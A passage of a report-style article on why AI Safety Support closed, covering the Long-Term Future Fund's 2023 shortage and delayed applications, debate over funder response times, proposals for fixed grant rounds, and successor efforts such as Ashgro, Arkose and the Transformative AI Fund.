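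He seems to have minded a clear rejection much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund funded him in one round and rejected him in a later one, and he thought that was fair enough when he saw which new projects had got the money. He had probably applied there more often than to the LTFF, mostly because it had deadlines.

Rejections can mislead people too. Hepburn gave the example of a funder that turns down a project because a better version might come along. Someone planning the better version hears that the first project couldn't get funding and gives up, thinking funders don't want this kind of work. Like the donor, they guess wrong about a funder's reasons. Hepburn didn't say how often this happens.

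### The LTFF had its own shortage

In early July 2023, the LTFF had roughly one month's money left. Bergal and colleagues reported that it had $992,870 in reserves on 3 July, after spending an average of about $1 million a month from March to May. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund had already raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022, and it now put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of those that cleared it. Bergal expected the fund to make several of these grants once it had raised more money.

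AISS may have been in that group. Hepburn's account is consistent with this, but neither he nor the fund said it was, and an application can also be delayed because nobody has got round to it. No fund manager seems to have publicly explained what happened to AISS's application.

Other applicants also didn't know what was happening with their applications. One reader of the EA Forum version of the report had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know that applications were on hold, and asked in a comment whether the fund had told people. Another person had applied at the end of April and sent two emails over the next four months without getting a reply. Someone from the fund apologised for missing the emails and said that an explanation should have just arrived.

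The managers disagreed about how bad this was. In another forum discussion, a critic named Ryan pointed out that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically four, and said that the LTFF didn't have it together "on a basic level". Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, called this "very fair" and said he had often felt the same way from the inside. The fund already had automatic deadline reminders, but he suspected that people who ignore one deadline find it easier to ignore the next. Caleb Parikh thought the criticism was unfair. He had heard similar complaints about the other main funders in the community, and the LTFF's mostly part-time staff had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in sixteen months, with a median response time of 29 days.

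The 29-day median is compatible with Hepburn's experience, because half of the applications took longer and any still waiting were presumably not counted. Someone with experience of ordinary charity fundraising guessed that even two months was faster than 80% of foundations, so the LTFF may have been quick by outside standards, but applicants had planned around the timeline on the website.

Another defender blamed a roughly fivefold rise in grant volume over one or two years. The payout report shows a smaller rise in applications, about 2.6-fold, though hard cases may have grown faster than the total. Ryan replied that an increase lasting that long is no longer a temporary shock, and that the fund should have adapted.

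It is hard to tell how typical Hepburn's experience was. On EA Funds' anonymous feedback form, people rated the processing time an average of 4.58 out of 5 across all its funds. After the closure, though, several people told Hepburn about bad experiences with funding. Some had received money more than once and still decided not to reapply, and a few had left the field. Both samples are probably skewed, because people who are still waiting may not fill in a feedback form, and people with a grievance are more likely to write to someone who has just aired one.

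The fund did raise money later that year, but too late to help AISS. Open Philanthropy had offered to give two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, and an update to *EA Funds organisational update* says that donors had used up the offer by 21 December 2023. If the limit applied to Open Philanthropy's share, small donors must have given at least $1.75 million, for a total of $5.25 million. That is about half of the $10 million the fund wanted for the coming year.

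### What Hepburn would have done instead

Hepburn also sketched how he would run an AI safety fund. Applications and donations would open on the same day and close together, for example on day 90. The fund would have a fixed budget and a fixed pool of applications, so it could rank the applications against each other and would have no reason to delay a good one in the hope of more money next week. It would promise a decision date that was "embarrassingly achievable". Afterwards it would publish how much applicants had requested and how much it had granted, so that rejected applicants would know money had been short, and some might help raise more.

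Fixed rounds would have prevented the misunderstanding with the donor, who could have looked up the date and the size of the shortfall. But someone speaking for the LTFF replied that many of its most valuable grants needed very quick decisions, and that some applications take far longer to evaluate than others. In a round, easy applications wait unnecessarily, and difficult ones may have to be rejected for lack of time. Hepburn accepted that his fund couldn't serve people in a hurry and thought other funds should do that, but there were few others in 2023, so the objection was serious. The LTFF could have told people it was short of money without changing its system.

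### What carried on

The pause applied only to AISS's own services. Hepburn had said that AI Safety Support Ltd would keep supporting its other projects, and it continued to support MATS. Open Philanthropy had recommended the grants for MATS's fourth cohort about a month before the announcement, so "AI Safety Support" was receiving over a million dollars for MATS in the same summer that AISS had no money for its own services. Whether the company charged MATS a fee is undocumented.

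The arrangement lasted at least until October 2024, when a grant recorded by Good Ventures funded up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,321,550 directly to MATS Research, so by then the programme had its own organisation to receive grants. CivicGraph's 2026 profile still lists AI Safety Support Ltd as a registered charity, but it is unclear which projects it supports.

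Hepburn moved on to Ashgro, an American charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects. As a public charity, it can receive the kind of donation that AISS had trouble accepting in 2020. One person who commented on the closure already knew about Ashgro and was excited. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, says Ashgro made the site possible by keeping bureaucracy away and helping to pay a team spread around the world. Another client praises "JJ and the team".

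Ashgro also has a more dependable way to pay its staff. It typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, so a project with a $1 million budget would bring in $50,000 to $100,000. The lower figure matches the yearly rate of the salary the LTFF paid Hepburn in 2021. Unlike most of AISS's users, Ashgro's clients already have grants to pay it from. Its income still depends on AI safety funders, but it is spread over many grant applications written by other people.

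Ashgro was still active in 2025 or later. It advertised for an operations associate and pointed applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations for examples of its projects. *Founder Toolkit*, an online directory for people starting AI safety organisations, also lists Ashgro.

The name AI Safety Support also survives there. *AI Safety Support*, a page on the donation website Every.org, describes AISS as hosted at Ashgro and has a fundraiser for the Virtual AI Safety Unconference, an online event for established and aspiring researchers. The event is quite similar to what Linsefors was organising in May 2020, before AISS had a name. The page doesn't show that the old services have restarted.

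Those services had mixed fates:

- **The calls** have a partial successor in AI Safety Quest, which a commenter on the closure called a grassroots version of several of AISS's main duties. Its volunteers don't need a salary grant, though they may have less time than someone doing the job full-time. Whether the project still offers calls in 2026 is unclear.
- **The Slack** stayed open after the announcement. Someone involved in running it said that moderation hadn't been too much of a burden but that it would be good if somebody else took ownership. Its present state is undocumented.
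- **Lots of Links** was easier to keep, because one person could update it occasionally. Linsefors was still doing so at the end of 2024.
- **The health coaching** is the hardest to trace, and it is unclear whether Gestal still offers sessions.

### Arkose tried something similar

Arkose, another small non-profit, began holding one-to-one calls a few months after AISS paused. It looked for experienced machine learning professionals, while AISS had talked to anyone who booked. Its staff emailed 200 to 500 people each week, and 2.3% responded. The calls averaged 37 minutes and covered the risks from AI, research directions close to the person's expertise, and specific jobs or funding. Arkose could also introduce people to 41 expert advisers. After their calls, 114 participants set goals for a later check-in.

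*Arkose is Closing* reports calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52% who gave feedback right after their first call, 78% felt it had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That is around 126 people, or about 40% of everyone Arkose spoke to. Some of the others may have benefited too, but people who found a call useless had less reason to fill in a form about it.

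Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding. It had applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and several minor ones, but received little or no feedback. When a commenter asked why funders hadn't been keener, Arkose guessed that they worried poor outreach would put senior people off the subject.

AISS never published numbers like these, but they might not have helped it get funded, since Arkose had them and closed anyway. Funders may have had good reasons to say no, but they rarely gave them, so anyone who later wants to offer such calls can't learn much from either closure.

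### The end of the LTFF

The LTFF itself closed in 2026. Parikh, who led it by then, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers wanted to do other work, and that many more funders were now making grants in AI safety. There was also legal friction. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, took a lot of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund.

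About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Habryka. It takes applications at any time, with awards planned roughly every three months, fairly close to the rounds Hepburn had wanted. Parikh promised that everyone with a pending application would get an answer, and that the fund would tell people directly if it forwarded their application.

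Roughly another $0.9 million was for the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds set up as a replacement. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs visitors there and says the old fund no longer takes applications or donations. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and its grants will typically be below $150,000. It covers field-building, so a project like AISS could apply. But *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the field already has many courses, fellowships and grants for developing people, and now mainly lacks new organisations. The fund aims to help with the first steps, and says that a first grant of $25,000, the amount Hepburn got in 2021, often decides whether a pilot happens. By 2023 AISS was three years old and needed continued funding for existing work, which fits the new fund's aims less well.

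The new fund accepts applications at any time, as the LTFF did, and calls quick and reliable responses one of its top priorities. It has not yet promised a response time because it doesn't want to publish one before it is confident it can meet it. It plans to report its actual response times in quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026.
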